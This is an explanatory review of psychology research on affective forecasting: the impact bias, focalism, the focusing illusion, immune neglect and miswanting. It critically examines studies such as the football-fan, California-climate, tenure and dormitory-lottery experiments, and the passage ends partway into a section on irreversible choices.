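# Affective Forecasting Errors: How People Mispredict What Will Satisfy Them

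## What an affective forecast is and how its accuracy is measured

Affective forecasting is the prediction of one's own future feelings. Psychologists use "affect" to mean feelings and moods, and people forecast it whenever they choose something for how it will make them feel. For example, a woman offered a job in another city can look up the salary, rents and train times, but she has to imagine living there to estimate how content she will be next winter and how much she will miss her friends. Those estimates are affective forecasts, and her decision may depend on them even if it seems to be about money and distance. Since the 1990s, psychologists have checked such forecasts against experienced affect, which is what people report feeling when the time or event arrives.

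*Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2003), a review by the two psychologists who named the field, divides a forecast into four parts: valence (whether the feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant), the specific emotion (such as joy, fear or disgust), intensity (how strong it will be at a given moment) and duration (how long it will last). People usually get the valence right. In one of Wilson and Gilbert's experiments, students competed for a hypothetical date. Every forecaster expected to be in a better mood after winning than after losing, and winners were, on average, in a better mood than losers. People also mostly name the right emotion.

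People predict intensity and duration less accurately. If the woman expects to be overjoyed in her first month and is only fairly pleased, she shows the intensity bias, the tendency to overestimate how strong a feeling will be. If she expects the pleasure to last two years and it is gone by the spring, she shows the durability bias, the tendency to overestimate how long a feeling will last. The impact bias is the tendency to overestimate either the intensity or the duration of one's emotional reaction to an event. People also underestimate their reactions, but researchers have reported this less often.

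"Durability bias" is the oldest of the three names, and it has caused some confusion. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) introduced it for a set of studies in which, for example, voters predicted how happy they would be a month after an election. A rating for one later date measures the intensity of a feeling after a delay, not its duration. Suppose a voter forecasts a happiness of 70 out of 100 for the third day after a victory but reports 50 on that day. Two different errors could produce this 20-point gap. The voter may have correctly expected to start at 90 but not foreseen how quickly the feeling would fade. Or the voter may have expected to start at 90 but started at only 70, then lost 20 points over three days as predicted.

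Wilson and Gilbert acknowledged the problem and adopted the broader term "impact bias" because of it. They added that for most purposes it doesn't matter whether people misjudge the intensity or the duration of a feeling, since the important point is that the event affects them less than they expected. That is fair for judging whether the job was worth taking, but less satisfactory for correcting the forecast, because someone who overestimates the initial feeling needs different advice from someone who underestimates how fast it fades. Single ratings have still remained the norm. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) could point to only a handful of studies that tested duration directly, either by asking how often people would be in a good or bad mood or by collecting forecasts and reports at several dates.

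Other terms name suspected causes of error. Focalism is thinking about a future event while neglecting everything else that will occupy one's mind. The related focusing illusion is giving an aspect of life, such as the climate, more weight when judging that life than it has when one is living it. Gilbert and Wilson use "psychological immune system" for the mostly unnoticed mental processes that soften bad feelings, and "immune neglect" for the failure to allow for those processes when predicting. Projection bias is overestimating how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones.

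### Absolute and relative accuracy

Whether people forecast well depends on what counts as a good forecast, and researchers use two measures. Absolute accuracy is how close the forecast level of feeling is to the experienced level. The usual statistic is the mean of forecast minus experience. With forecasts f and experiences e from n people:

mean error = [(f₁ − e₁) + (f₂ − e₂) + … + (fₙ − eₙ)] / n

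Relative accuracy is how well higher forecasts go with higher experienced feeling, whatever the levels. Here the statistic is the correlation:

r = Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(eᵢ − ē) / √[Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² × Σ(eᵢ − ē)²]

where f̄ and ē are the two averages. It runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose three people forecast 80, 60 and 40 and then experience 60, 40 and 20. Every forecast is 20 points too high, so the mean error is 20 and the forecasts are poor by the absolute measure. The forecasts differ from their average of 60 by +20, 0 and −20, and the experiences differ from their average of 40 by the same amounts. The correlation is therefore 800 / √(800 × 800) = 1, which makes the forecasts perfect by the relative measure.

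Both statistics can also look good when something is wrong. Let the three forecast 90, 50 and 10 and experience 60, 50 and 40. The correlation is again 1, and the mean error is zero, because the first person's 30 points too many cancel the third person's 30 too few. Yet two of the three have greatly exaggerated how far they would move from the middle of the scale, which is exactly what the impact bias predicts. For this reason it makes sense to compute the error for good and bad events separately. ("Absolute" refers to the level of feeling. The plus and minus signs stay in.)

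The two kinds of error harm different decisions. If the first set of figures represents one woman's forecasts for three jobs, she ranks them correctly and takes the best one, so the 20-point overestimate does her no harm as long as she must take one of the three. But suppose she can also stay where she is, in a life she knows well and correctly rates at 65. She forecasts 80 for the best job, moves, and gets 60. Overestimation also distorts how much a person will pay or give up. She might accept a long separation from her partner for a gain of 15 points that never comes. Wilson and Gilbert, in a shorter 2005 article also called *Affective Forecasting*, give the example of car buyers, who might do better to spend their money on something else if they overestimate how much pleasure a new car will bring and for how long.

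Poor relative accuracy does harm when it leads people to rank their options wrongly, but only correlations across one person's options can show whether it does. Many studies instead correlate across people, testing whether those who expect to feel worst do feel worst. The psychologists Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling did this in 2012 with the raw data of 16 earlier studies and 1,074 people, and found that forecasters were more accurate in relative than in absolute terms. Such correlations are useful for comparing people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, Gosling gives the example of an HIV clinic, which could find out in advance which clients will take a positive result hardest and prepare them. A woman choosing between jobs, however, needs her own higher forecasts to go with her own better experiences. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues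 (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, separate comparisons between people from comparisons within a person by also testing whether someone who forecasts a better day than usual for themselves then has one. But this test covers only the days people actually had, and a test of choice would also need forecasts and experiences for the alternatives they turned down.

### How researchers compare forecast with experience

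Researchers compare forecasts with later reports either from the same people or from a different group. Only the same-person design pairs each forecast with a report, which is needed to calculate a correlation, but making a forecast can alter the experience. Wilson and Gilbert noticed this informally when people made forecasts just before the event. People may feel bound to report what they predicted, or the expectation may change what they feel. An experiment with cartoons supports the second explanation. Wilson and three colleagues showed participants six cartoons, of which the first three were fairly funny and the last three were not. Participants who had heard that earlier viewers found all six very funny rated the last three as highly as the first three. Secret video recordings also showed more mirth on their faces than on the faces of participants with no such expectation. This effect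 brings the experience closer to the forecast and so hides forecasting errors.

Using separate groups avoids the problem if the groups are alike. In the dating experiment, chance decided who won, so the comparison is sound. The comparison is less reliable in a well-known study by Gilbert and colleagues, which compared the happiness forecasts of assistant professors awaiting a tenure decision (the grant of a permanent post) with the reported happiness of former assistant professors at the same university who had already been granted or denied tenure. Tenure is not granted at random, and people who went through the process years earlier may differ from those still waiting.

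Results also depend on which feeling people are asked about. In *Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000), college football fans predicted their "general level of happiness", on a scale from 1 to 9, for the day of a game and each of the seven days after it. Before the 2008 American presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked some students that kind of question and asked others how happy they would feel about Barack Obama being elected. The correct answers to the two questions can differ greatly. In a diary study that Levine and colleagues describe, people's day-to-day emotions were no different a few months after the attacks of September 11, 2001 than a few months before, but the same people reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when asked about the attacks. A forecast of lasting distress would have been right about their feelings toward the attacks but wrong about their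 day-to-day emotions. Forecasters who have just imagined an event may also take a question about their general happiness to be about the event, and Levine and colleagues argue that this explains part of the apparent overestimation.

The last main choice is whether to collect ratings during the experience or ask for a summary afterwards, which depends on memory. Patients looking back on a colonoscopy judge it largely by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Moeck and colleagues used both methods with 209 people in Australia, who rated their feelings nine times a day and again each evening. Forecasts of the next day's negative feelings were almost six points too high on a 100-point scale when compared with the ratings in the moment, but showed no reliable error when compared with the evening summaries. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts match summaries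 better because both draw on memory. If so, the closer match does not make the evening rating the better standard. To find out what a commute is like, they recommend asking people during it, although people deciding whether to repeat an experience will probably rely on their memory of it.

All these designs rely on people's own ratings and assume that a 7 means the same in the forecast as in the report. Some evidence supports relying on these ratings. Wilson and colleagues note that the single question about happiness "these days" correlates above 0.8 with longer questionnaires. Wilson and Gilbert report that in a version of the dating experiment, participants could also choose a dose of what they believed was a mood-lifting herbal drug. Those who only imagined losing asked for a significantly larger dose than those who had lost, which fits the ratings and does not depend on how anyone used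 a scale.

### Miswanting

*Miswanting* (Gilbert and Wilson, 2000) links forecasts to choices by treating wanting as a prediction of liking. On this view, to want a doughnut is to expect that eating one will make you feel better, and that expectation can be wrong. Miswanting is wanting something that you will like less than you expect, or dreading something that will prove less bad than you expect. The definition suits wants that rest on expected feeling, but some wants do not. For example, a woman who takes a job to pay for her brother's care has not miswanted if she is unhappy there, as long as she wanted the money for him and he gets it. Gilbert and Wilson say only that statements about wanting tend to concern well-being.

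Gilbert and Wilson trace miswanting to three sources. One is that people may imagine the wrong event, because "a party" or "a job" can mean many things and they picture just one. In a study by Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance, which Wilson and Gilbert describe, women read about a job interview in which the interviewer asks three sexually harassing questions. They mostly expected to feel angry, and 68 per cent said they would refuse to answer at least one of the questions. Other women were asked the questions in what they believed was a real interview. They mainly felt afraid, and all of them answered every question. The women who only read about the interview had pictured a situation in which it was easy to object.

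People may also know what the event will be like but have a wrong theory about themselves. Daniel Read and George Loewenstein asked participants to choose in advance the snacks they would eat on three consecutive Mondays. Many mixed their favourite with their second favourite for variety. The week between snacks already provided enough variety, so they were disappointed when they got the second favourite. Finally, people may misread the feeling they have while imagining an event. A visitor who hears good news from home on the morning she tours the new city may attribute her good mood to the city. For feelings over longer periods, Gilbert and Wilson add focalism and immune neglect, which can mislead people even when they correctly predict their first reaction.

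A choice can disappoint without being miswanting. If the firm closes its new office a month after the woman arrives, she has mispredicted what would happen, and her forecast of life in the job was never tested. A job that exists but is unlike the one she pictured is harder to classify. Gilbert and Wilson count this as miswanting, yet her mistake was about the facts of the job, and a longer visit might have corrected it. Such mistakes also cannot explain why people generally overestimate, since a mistaken picture can be too gloomy as easily as too bright. According to Wilson and Gilbert, the impact bias appears even when people know what the event is likely to involve.

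People can also forecast correctly and then act against the forecast. Bownds (2006), in *Why don't we choose what makes us happy?*, summarises a review by Christopher Hsee and Reid Hastie that separates biased predictions from failures to follow one's predictions. Hsee and Zhang (2004) set out terms that fit this distinction, taken from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman: predicted utility is what people think will make them happy, decision utility is what they choose, and experienced utility is what does make them happy. Miswanting is a gap between predicted and experienced utility. A woman who correctly predicts that she would be happier staying at home, but moves because refusing a higher salary seems foolish, has a gap between predicted and decision utility. An observer who knows only that she moved and is unhappy cannot tell whether this was miswanting without also knowing what she predicted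 before the move.

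## Too much weight on the thing being thought about

When people predict how an event will affect their happiness, they think about the event and little else. In the late 1990s, two groups of psychologists traced forecasting errors to this narrow focus. Wilson, Gilbert and their colleagues called it focalism, and David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman called it the focusing illusion. Focalism is about overlooking what else will happen after the event, while the focusing illusion is about overlooking what else a person's life contains, though Wilson and colleagues treated the two terms as names for the same idea.

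Suppose the woman with the job offer imagines hearing that she got the job. She pictures the news by itself, without the leaking roof, the tax return and the visit from her sister that will fill the same month, so she assumes it will often be on her mind. Because she expects to feel glad whenever she thinks of it, she forecasts a happier month than she will have. Even without foreseeing the leak, she could expect that something would take up her attention.

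Focalism explains why people also overestimate their reactions to good news. Immune neglect could not explain this because the psychological immune system softens only bad feelings. Before the 1996 presidential election, for example, Democrats expected to be substantially happier in the week after a Clinton victory, but they were no happier after he won than before.

### The football studies

If people overestimate because they imagine an event in isolation, reminding them of the rest of their lives should moderate their forecasts. Wilson and colleagues tested this on 88 football fans at the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech, one to two months before their teams played each other in 1995. About half the fans first filled in a "prospective diary", which the researchers presented as part of a different study. They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as classes,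 meals and seeing friends, on the Monday or Tuesday after the game. Then they wrote down what they expected to be doing in each hour of that day.

The diary made no reliable difference to forecasts for the day of the game. But fans who had filled it in predicted that their happiness over the next three days would be closer to its usual level, whether they were imagining a win or a loss. They also expected to think about the game less. When Wilson and colleagues held expected thinking constant in a regression, the diary had a smaller effect on the happiness forecasts, as it should if it works by changing how much people expect to think about the game. The same analysis gave a clear result when they pooled four studies, although only the first was statistically significant on its own. They acknowledge that the analysis cannot establish which change came first. Fans may have changed their happiness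 forecasts and then adjusted their estimates of how much they would think about the game.

To measure how fans actually felt, the researchers asked 263 other students to rate their happiness on Mondays or Tuesdays over five weeks in 1997. Virginia students were, if anything, slightly happier after their team lost than after it won, and happiest after Thanksgiving weekend, when there was no game. Virginia Tech students were about equally happy in every case. After Virginia beat Virginia Tech, the two groups' happiness did not differ reliably. Some of the students also listed what they had thought about that day, and only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned the game.

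These were different fans and different games, so Wilson and colleagues also compared the forecasts of 27 Virginia fans with how the same fans later felt. Fans without the diary expected to be 1.43 points above their usual happiness on the day after a win, on the 9-point scale. Virginia won, and they reported being 0.14 points below it. Fans with the diary expected to be 0.08 points above and were 0.54 below. The error was therefore about 1.6 points without the diary and 0.6 with it, but the sample was small and the difference between the two errors was not statistically significant (p = .10). The diary group also started out happier, averaging 7.5 against 6.7, which left them less room on the scale to predict a rise. There is therefore stronger evidence that the diary moderates forecasts than that it makes them more accurate.

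The diary might also have worked by reminding fans of activities that would offset their feelings about the game. Fans who remember that they have to study on Sunday may expect boredom to cancel the pleasure of a win, however often they think about the game. To test this, Wilson and colleagues asked 73 students to imagine a fatal collision between a space shuttle and the Mir space station. One version of the diary listed pleasant, unpleasant and neutral activities, and another listed only neutral ones such as cooking. If cancelling feelings were responsible, the neutral diary should have moderated the forecasts less, but both versions moderated them about equally. In a final study, 62 students imagined the United States winning a war against Iraq. Those who had first described a typical weekday, with no date attached, predicted a rise in happiness of 1.08 points, compared with 2.16 for the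 others. None of the diary group guessed what the researchers expected, so it is unlikely that these students were just trying to please the researchers.

The evidence for the theory has two weaknesses. The diary lowered how much people expected to think about the event, but it did not reliably raise how much they expected to think about other things. And no study cleanly compared how much people expected to think about an event with how much they later did. Wilson and colleagues did ask the 27 fans after the game how much they had been thinking about it, and those without the diary reported more such thoughts, in line with their forecasts. The researchers set this result aside because the question mentioned the game and might have reminded fans of their predictions. That is reasonable, but it leaves the middle step of focalism, overestimating how often the event will come to mind, resting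 mainly on the thought lists of other fans. Even so, 3 answers in 283 is so few that most fans who expected to dwell on the game for days were probably wrong.

### The focusing illusion

The focusing illusion can be written as a formula. Suppose a person's satisfaction with life, L, is a weighted sum of their satisfaction with its various aspects:

L = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is satisfaction with one aspect, such as climate or social life, and each w is the weight of that aspect, with the weights adding up to 1. In an invented example, a student in Michigan and a student in California both rate their social life and their studies at 3 on a scale from −5 to +5. The Michigan student rates the climate at 0 and the Californian rates it at 3. If climate has no weight in daily life and the other two aspects have 0.5 each, both students have a life satisfaction of 3.

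Someone comparing the two lives notices the weather, because that is where they differ. Suppose this observer gives climate a weight of 0.2 and the other aspects 0.4 each:

- Michigan: (0.2 × 0) + (0.4 × 3) + (0.4 × 3) = 2.4
- California: (0.2 × 3) + (0.4 × 3) + (0.4 × 3) = 3.0

The observer predicts a gap of 0.6 where none exists, despite knowing exactly how satisfied each student is with each aspect.

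In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) looked for such a gap among 1,993 students at two Midwestern universities and two in Southern California. They wanted to know whether people can judge how a change of climate would affect future generations. Some students rated their own lives, overall and on 11 specific aspects. Others rated the life of "a student with your values and interests" at one of the other universities, in either region. All used a scale from −5 to +5.

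After adjustment for differences such as ethnicity, the life satisfaction of students in California and the Midwest differed by only 0.01 points. But students who rated someone else's satisfaction expected Californians to be more satisfied. Midwesterners predicted a gap of 0.57 points and Californians predicted 0.64. More than 1,000 students rated their own lives, so the margin of error on the reported gap is a little over 0.2 points. The study could have missed a small real difference, but not one as large as the students predicted.

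The students were right that Californians like their climate better. Residents' ratings of their climate differed by 2.35 points, and the students predicted differences of 3.12 and 2.45. Dividing the gap in overall life satisfaction by the gap in climate ratings gives a rough estimate of the weight placed on climate, assuming nothing else differed. That weight was about 0.18 for Midwestern predictors, 0.26 for Californian predictors and close to zero for people rating their own lives.

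Schkade and Kahneman then tested which aspects accounted for the predicted gap. Region no longer had a significant effect on predicted life satisfaction once they included predicted satisfaction with overall climate, winter weather, summer weather, outdoor activities or cultural opportunities in the regression. The effect remained significant when they included job prospects, finances, safety or academic opportunities. Natural beauty did not account for the gap either, since each group thought the other region was more beautiful.

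The result for culture was different from that for climate. Both groups predicted that Californians would be much more satisfied with their cultural opportunities, by 1.27 and 2.12 points, yet residents of the two regions rated theirs almost equally. The students imagined an advantage that residents did not report, which in the formula is an error in s and perhaps also in w. Schkade and Kahneman recognise that a general belief that California is better may also have raised all its ratings. The regression can't separate this from a true effect of attention, because the same people supplied all the predictions. Students also rated climate as more important for someone in the other region than for someone in their own, which is a more direct sign of shifting attention, but the difference was small (3.28 against 3.06 on a 5-point scale).

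The students exaggerated the difference between California and the Midwest, but they did not overestimate life in California. On average they rated the life of a similar student at 1.99, while students rated their own lives at 2.79. The gap between their predictions for the two regions was about 0.6, so they predicted roughly 2.3 for California and 1.7 for the Midwest, both below what residents reported.

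### Other explanations of the California result

Schkade and Kahneman compared people living in different places at one time, so equal satisfaction does not prove that climate has no effect. A sunny climate might make Californians happier while something else, such as higher living costs, makes them less happy. If so, the students overlooked a drawback but may have weighted the weather correctly. The ratings give this explanation only limited support, because Californian students were no less satisfied with their finances than Midwestern students, and not significantly less satisfied with any of the other ten aspects. But many students don't yet pay for a house, so the explanation could still hold for older residents.

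The other difficulty is that the standard of comparison is overall life satisfaction. People may not think of the weather when asked how satisfied they are with life, even if it lifts their mood every morning. Schkade and Kahneman themselves think that climate makes a real difference to experience but that people neglect it when they judge their lives as a whole. Such judgments depend on what comes to mind. In an earlier experiment they describe, students' happiness was only weakly related to how many dates they had had in the past month when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first. So climate's near-zero weight in the California study applies to judgments of life as a whole, and its weight in daily moods could be larger.

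Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?* (2006) by asking about moods. Working women in Texas reported what share of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood and estimated the share for people in various circumstances. The table compares differences between groups, in percentage points of time spent in a bad mood.

| Circumstances compared | Reported difference | Predicted difference |
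|---|---|---|
| Income below $20,000 or above $100,000 | 12.2 | 32.0 |
| Close supervision at work or not | 17.4 | 42.1 |
| No health insurance or excellent benefits | 4.5 | 30.5 |
| Alone or married (women over 40) | −1.7 | 13.2 |

The women exaggerated all these differences, mostly by overestimating how bad the worse circumstances were. They predicted that people on the lowest incomes spent 58 per cent of their time in a bad mood, but the reported figure was 32 per cent. For the highest incomes, they predicted 26 per cent and the reported figure was 20 per cent. Higher income did go with better moods, but the difference was smaller than the women predicted. The comparison groups were small, however, with about 60 women at each end of the income range, and the women were again judging other people's moods.

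People make a similar error about themselves. Schkade and Kahneman cite a study by George Loewenstein and Shane Frederick, who asked one group how various changes would affect their well-being over the next ten years, and another group how matching changes had affected theirs over the past ten. The first group expected the changes to matter much more than the second group thought they had. Because participants judged their own lives, the objection that forecasters know too little about strangers doesn't apply, but the study relies on people's ability to judge what caused their past happiness.

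### A housing lottery

In *Location, Location, Location*, Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) studied students whose university assigned them to dormitories at random. Random assignment dealt with the problem that people who live in different places also differ in other ways. Before the assignment, the students predicted on a 7-point scale how happy they would be a year later in a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected the assignment to make a large difference, but Wilson and Gilbert report that a year later, students in the two kinds of dormitory were almost equally happy.

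The students' forecasts depended heavily on physical features, such as location, which varied widely between houses. Social features varied less and had less influence on the forecasts. Yet when Dunn and colleagues asked the students directly what determines happiness, the students correctly said that social features matter more. In a second experiment, the researchers traced part of this discrepancy to the students' habit of focusing on how the houses differed and ignoring what they had in common.

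Ignoring shared features is not a mistake in itself. In the weighted sum, the difference between house A and house B is

L_A − L_B = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)

where a and b are the satisfactions with each aspect of the two houses. Any aspect that is equally good in both drops out. A student who wants only to pick the better house can therefore ignore the friends she would make in either. The error comes when the location, now the only thing in view, seems to determine most of her happiness. She may still pick the right house, but she will dread the wrong one too much.

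### Comparing options side by side

People often compare options when choosing, which can exaggerate differences they would hardly notice afterwards. A house hunter who sees a 3,000-square-foot house and a 4,000-square-foot one on the same day notices the extra space at once, but after the move she lives in only one of them. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) call the first situation joint evaluation and the second separate evaluation. They argue that in separate evaluation people can tell whether something is good or bad but have little sense of how good or how bad. Comparison should therefore exaggerate differences of degree, such as salaries of $60,000 and $70,000, but not differences between good and bad, such as an interesting job and a tedious one.

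In one study, 249 students imagined trying to sell a book of their own poems on campus. Some compared four outcomes, with 0, 80, 160 or 240 buyers, and predicted how happy each would make them on a 9-point scale. The rest considered only one outcome. Students who compared expected 240 buyers to make them 5.2 points happier than 80 would, but the difference between the groups who saw a single outcome was only 0.7 points. The pattern reversed for 0 and 80 buyers, where the gap was 1.7 points among students who compared and 5.0 points between the single-outcome groups. The bias disappeared when the outcome was a professor's grade, which students can judge without seeing the alternatives.

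These students all imagined the outcome, so the experiment compares only predictions. Another of Hsee and Zhang's experiments, with 243 students in China, also measured experience. Some students chose between recalling a failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate and recalling a success while eating a 5-gram one, and about 65 per cent chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students were given one option without knowing about the other. Those who recalled a success and ate the smaller chocolate were much happier than those who recalled a failure and ate the larger one, at 2.4 against −0.7 on a scale from −4 to +4. The size of the chocolate made no difference to how much these students enjoyed it.

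Hsee and Zhang conclude that comparison misled the choosers about the chocolate. But the choosers' own predictions favored the success task with the small chocolate. On average, those choosing for themselves rated the success task 2.17 and the small chocolate 1.02, a total of 3.19. They rated the failure task −0.96 and the large chocolate 2.31, a total of 1.35. Adding ratings this way is crude, but it suggests that many students took the larger chocolate without expecting that option to be more pleasant overall, and a better forecast would not have corrected that.

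Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the experiments with 824 online participants. They replicated the poetry result. The other experiment compared predictions about longer and shorter lists of positive or negative words with how people felt after working through one, and its results did not replicate consistently. They did not repeat the chocolate experiment. The support is therefore strongest where people only imagine the outcome.

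### What people who move report

Direct replications of the California study are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from people who changed homes. Galiani and co-authors studied extremely poor families in several countries who received better housing. After 16 months, the families reported substantially higher well-being, but about eight months later 60 per cent of that gain had disappeared. A family could therefore be right that a better house would make them happier but overestimate how much happier they would be after two years. The study cannot show whether families made this mistake, because the researchers did not compare the families' experiences with forecasts.

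Even the effect of a move can be hard to establish from happiness ratings. The American programme Moving to Opportunity offered poor families help to move to better-off neighbourhoods. The economists Bond and Lang showed that whether it made people happier depends on how one assumes the happiness behind the ratings is distributed. The conclusion reverses if one assumes a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, instead of a normal one, which is symmetrical. Average ratings, including those in the California study, depend on similar assumptions.

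In *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2020) used a survey that followed the same people for years and asked them to predict their life satisfaction five years ahead. People who moved into a home they had bought became more satisfied, but over the long term they gained less than they had forecast. This meets both objections to the California study, since the buyers predicted their own satisfaction and the researchers could compare each forecast with what followed. The study does not show that focusing caused the error, because buyers may also have failed to foresee how quickly they would get used to the house. In the version published in 2022, Odermatt and Stutzer found the overestimate among people who had moved mainly to buy, and buyers with extrinsic goals, such as money and status, accounted for it.

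## Failing to foresee one's own coping

Suppose the firm had turned the woman down. She expects to be unhappy until the summer, and that evening she is miserable. Within a week she has remembered that the interviewer arrived late, that rents in the city are very high and that a friend hated working for the firm. All of this may be true, but without deciding to, she has picked out the facts that make the loss seem smaller. Within a month she feels almost as good as she did before the rejection.

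Gilbert and colleagues use the term "psychological immune system" for a group of defences that psychologists had studied separately, such as rationalization, positive illusions and blaming failure on circumstances. These defences work only if the event hurts enough to trigger them and can be explained away. They also have to go largely unnoticed, since someone who catches herself making excuses may stop believing them. People therefore know little about their own defences, which helps to explain immune neglect, the failure to take these defences into account when predicting one's feelings.

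These defences work only on bad feelings, so immune neglect should lead people to overestimate only their reactions to bad events. Gilbert and colleagues list five other causes of overestimation: picturing the wrong event, holding a wrong theory about one's feelings, exaggerating for a motive such as bracing oneself, focalism, and undercorrection (imagining one's first reaction and then allowing too little for the passage of time). All five can distort forecasts of good events too. If immune neglect matters, people should make larger errors about bad events than about good ones. They should also fail to distinguish bad events that are easy to explain away from those that are not.

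### Break-ups, tenure and an election

Gilbert and colleagues first compared good and bad events outside the laboratory, using a happiness scale from 1 to 7. Among 532 students in Texas, those who had never been through a break-up predicted that their happiness would be 3.89 two months after one. Students who had broken up within the past two months reported 5.42, about the same as the forecasters' current happiness of 5.27. Forecasts of happiness in a new relationship were accurate. Single students predicted 5.79 for six months into one, and students with partners reported 5.91 if they had been together for up to six months and 5.71 if longer.

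These were different people, however, and some of the separated students may have wanted the break-up. The tenure study avoids the second problem, because hardly any assistant professor wants to be denied tenure. Professors awaiting a decision predicted an average happiness of 3.42 over the first five years after a denial, while those who had been denied tenure in the past five years reported 4.71. But only seven professors were in the latter group, and their ratings varied so much that the margin of error on their average is about 1.8 points either way. For the sixth to tenth years, the forecast of 4.97 was close to the reported 5.23. The professors expected to recover, but they may have underestimated how soon.

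They also overestimated their happiness in the first five years after getting tenure, predicting 5.90 when recent winners reported 5.24. Immune neglect cannot explain this error, but focalism or a wrong theory about how much tenure changes a life might. Whatever caused it may also have affected their forecasts for being denied tenure. If it shifted both forecasts by the same amount, it accounts for about half of the 1.29-point error in the denial forecasts that might otherwise be attributed to immune neglect.

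The election study followed the same people over time. Researchers questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in 1994, when George W. Bush defeated Ann Richards to become governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them a month later. Richards supporters had predicted a happiness of 4.07 if she lost, but they reported 5.33. Bush supporters had predicted 4.90 and reported 4.40, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a group. (The article gives their number as 15 in one place and 10 in another.)

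Richards supporters had also changed their minds about Bush. Before the election, they rated him 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor and expected to give him the same rating a month after he won. When that month had passed, they rated him 3.60. His record as governor cannot explain the change, because he had not yet taken office. His own supporters rated him no higher than before. We would expect this pattern if people were making the best of a result they could not change.

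Across the three studies, the average effect size for overestimating reactions, expressed as a correlation, was between 0.38 and 0.41 for bad events and between 0.02 and 0.12 for good events. This difference fits immune neglect, but Gilbert and colleagues point out that the bad events may have been more extreme than the good ones. The scale may also contribute because it leaves much more room to exaggerate a fall than a rise. Someone who starts at 5.27 out of 7 can predict a rise of at most 1.73 points but a fall of up to 4.27.

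### Making a blow easier to explain away

The other three studies tested immune neglect more directly by making a bad event either easy or hard to rationalize. Gilbert and colleagues told forecasters what the event would involve and asked them to predict their feelings at most a few minutes after it. This made it unlikely that people would picture the wrong event or that other events would distract them.

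In one study, 73 students read descriptions of three personality types: mundane, good and extraordinary. Some were then told that either a computer program or two experienced clinicians had classified them as mundane. Five minutes later, among students who thought well of themselves, those classified by the computer rated their happiness at 5.31, compared with 3.80 for those classified by the clinicians. Students with similar opinions of themselves who only predicted their happiness expected 3.40 after the computer's verdict and 4.36 after the clinicians'. They did not foresee how easily they would dismiss the computer's verdict. They did not underestimate their happiness after the clinicians' verdict, which fits the theory because that verdict was harder to dismiss. But two of these four groups had only five people each.

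Another study used a newspaper story about a baby who suffocated in a collapsed playpen. In one version, the parents had bought the playpen for a dollar at a garage sale and the babysitter had forgotten to lock it, so readers had someone to blame. In the other, nobody was at fault. Gilbert and colleagues reasoned that blaming someone comforts readers by preserving their belief that the world is fair and controllable. Women who read only a summary expected the full story to raise their fear and worry by about the same amount in either version, by 2.21 points with someone to blame and 2.42 without. Among women who read the full story, fear and worry rose by 0.12 points with someone to blame and 1.34 without.

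The versions differed in more than blame. The baby in the first was severely brain-damaged, had only two or three years to live and came from a poor family in Mississippi. The baby in the other was healthy and lived in Virginia, where the readers were students. The students may have found the first story less frightening because it felt remote from their own lives, so the study cannot show that blame comforted them.

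The last study tracked feelings over time. Women applied for a $25 job by reading their answers to questions aloud, believing that business students were listening in another room. Some thought a single student would decide based on barely relevant questions. Others thought three students would hear answers to relevant questions and reject an applicant only if all three agreed. Every woman then received a rejection letter. The table shows changes in happiness since arrival, on a 10-point scale, for the 39 women who made forecasts.

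| Rejection and time of rating | Forecast change | Reported change | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, immediately | −2.11 | −0.68 | 1.43 |
| Unfair, immediately | −2.10 | −0.40 | 1.70 |
| Fair, after 10 minutes | −2.00 | −1.26 | 0.74 |
| Unfair, after 10 minutes | −1.90 | 0.00 | 1.90 |

This study helps separate immune neglect from simple fading. After ten minutes, the women's error was more than twice as large for the unfair rejection, which was easier to explain away. If they had only forgotten that bad feelings fade, they should have made the same error in both conditions, since ten minutes passed in each.

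The statistical evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. The women's reports after ten minutes differed significantly between the two conditions and their forecasts did not, but that does not show that reports and forecasts followed different patterns. The direct test of whether the gap between forecast and report developed differently after fair and unfair rejections was not significant (p = .181), nor was the corresponding test in the playpen study (p = .25). A similar test in the personality study was significant among students who thought well of themselves (p < .03).

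The timing also fits the theory poorly. The women were already much less upset than they had predicted when they first rated their feelings. Either their defences worked almost at once, or the rejection never hurt as much as they had expected, which would be an intensity bias that defences aren't needed to explain. Also, the gap between the two groups grew over the ten minutes more because the fairly rejected women fell by a further 0.58 points than because the unfairly rejected women gained 0.40.

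People may also have hidden their disappointment to save face. Gilbert and colleagues reply that the students the clinicians had classified had the same reason to hide it but admitted to feeling worse. The studies therefore give some evidence that people recover more easily when they can find an excuse, but weaker evidence that failing to foresee this makes their forecasts too gloomy.

### Choices that cannot be undone

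People who do not know about their own defences may make choices that keep those defences from working. A man who can return a sweater may keep checking it for faults, but if the sale is final, he has more reason to look for things to like. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) tested whether people foresee this difference. They taught Harvard students to print photographs, then asked each to give up one of two prints. Only some students could swap the prints over the next few days.

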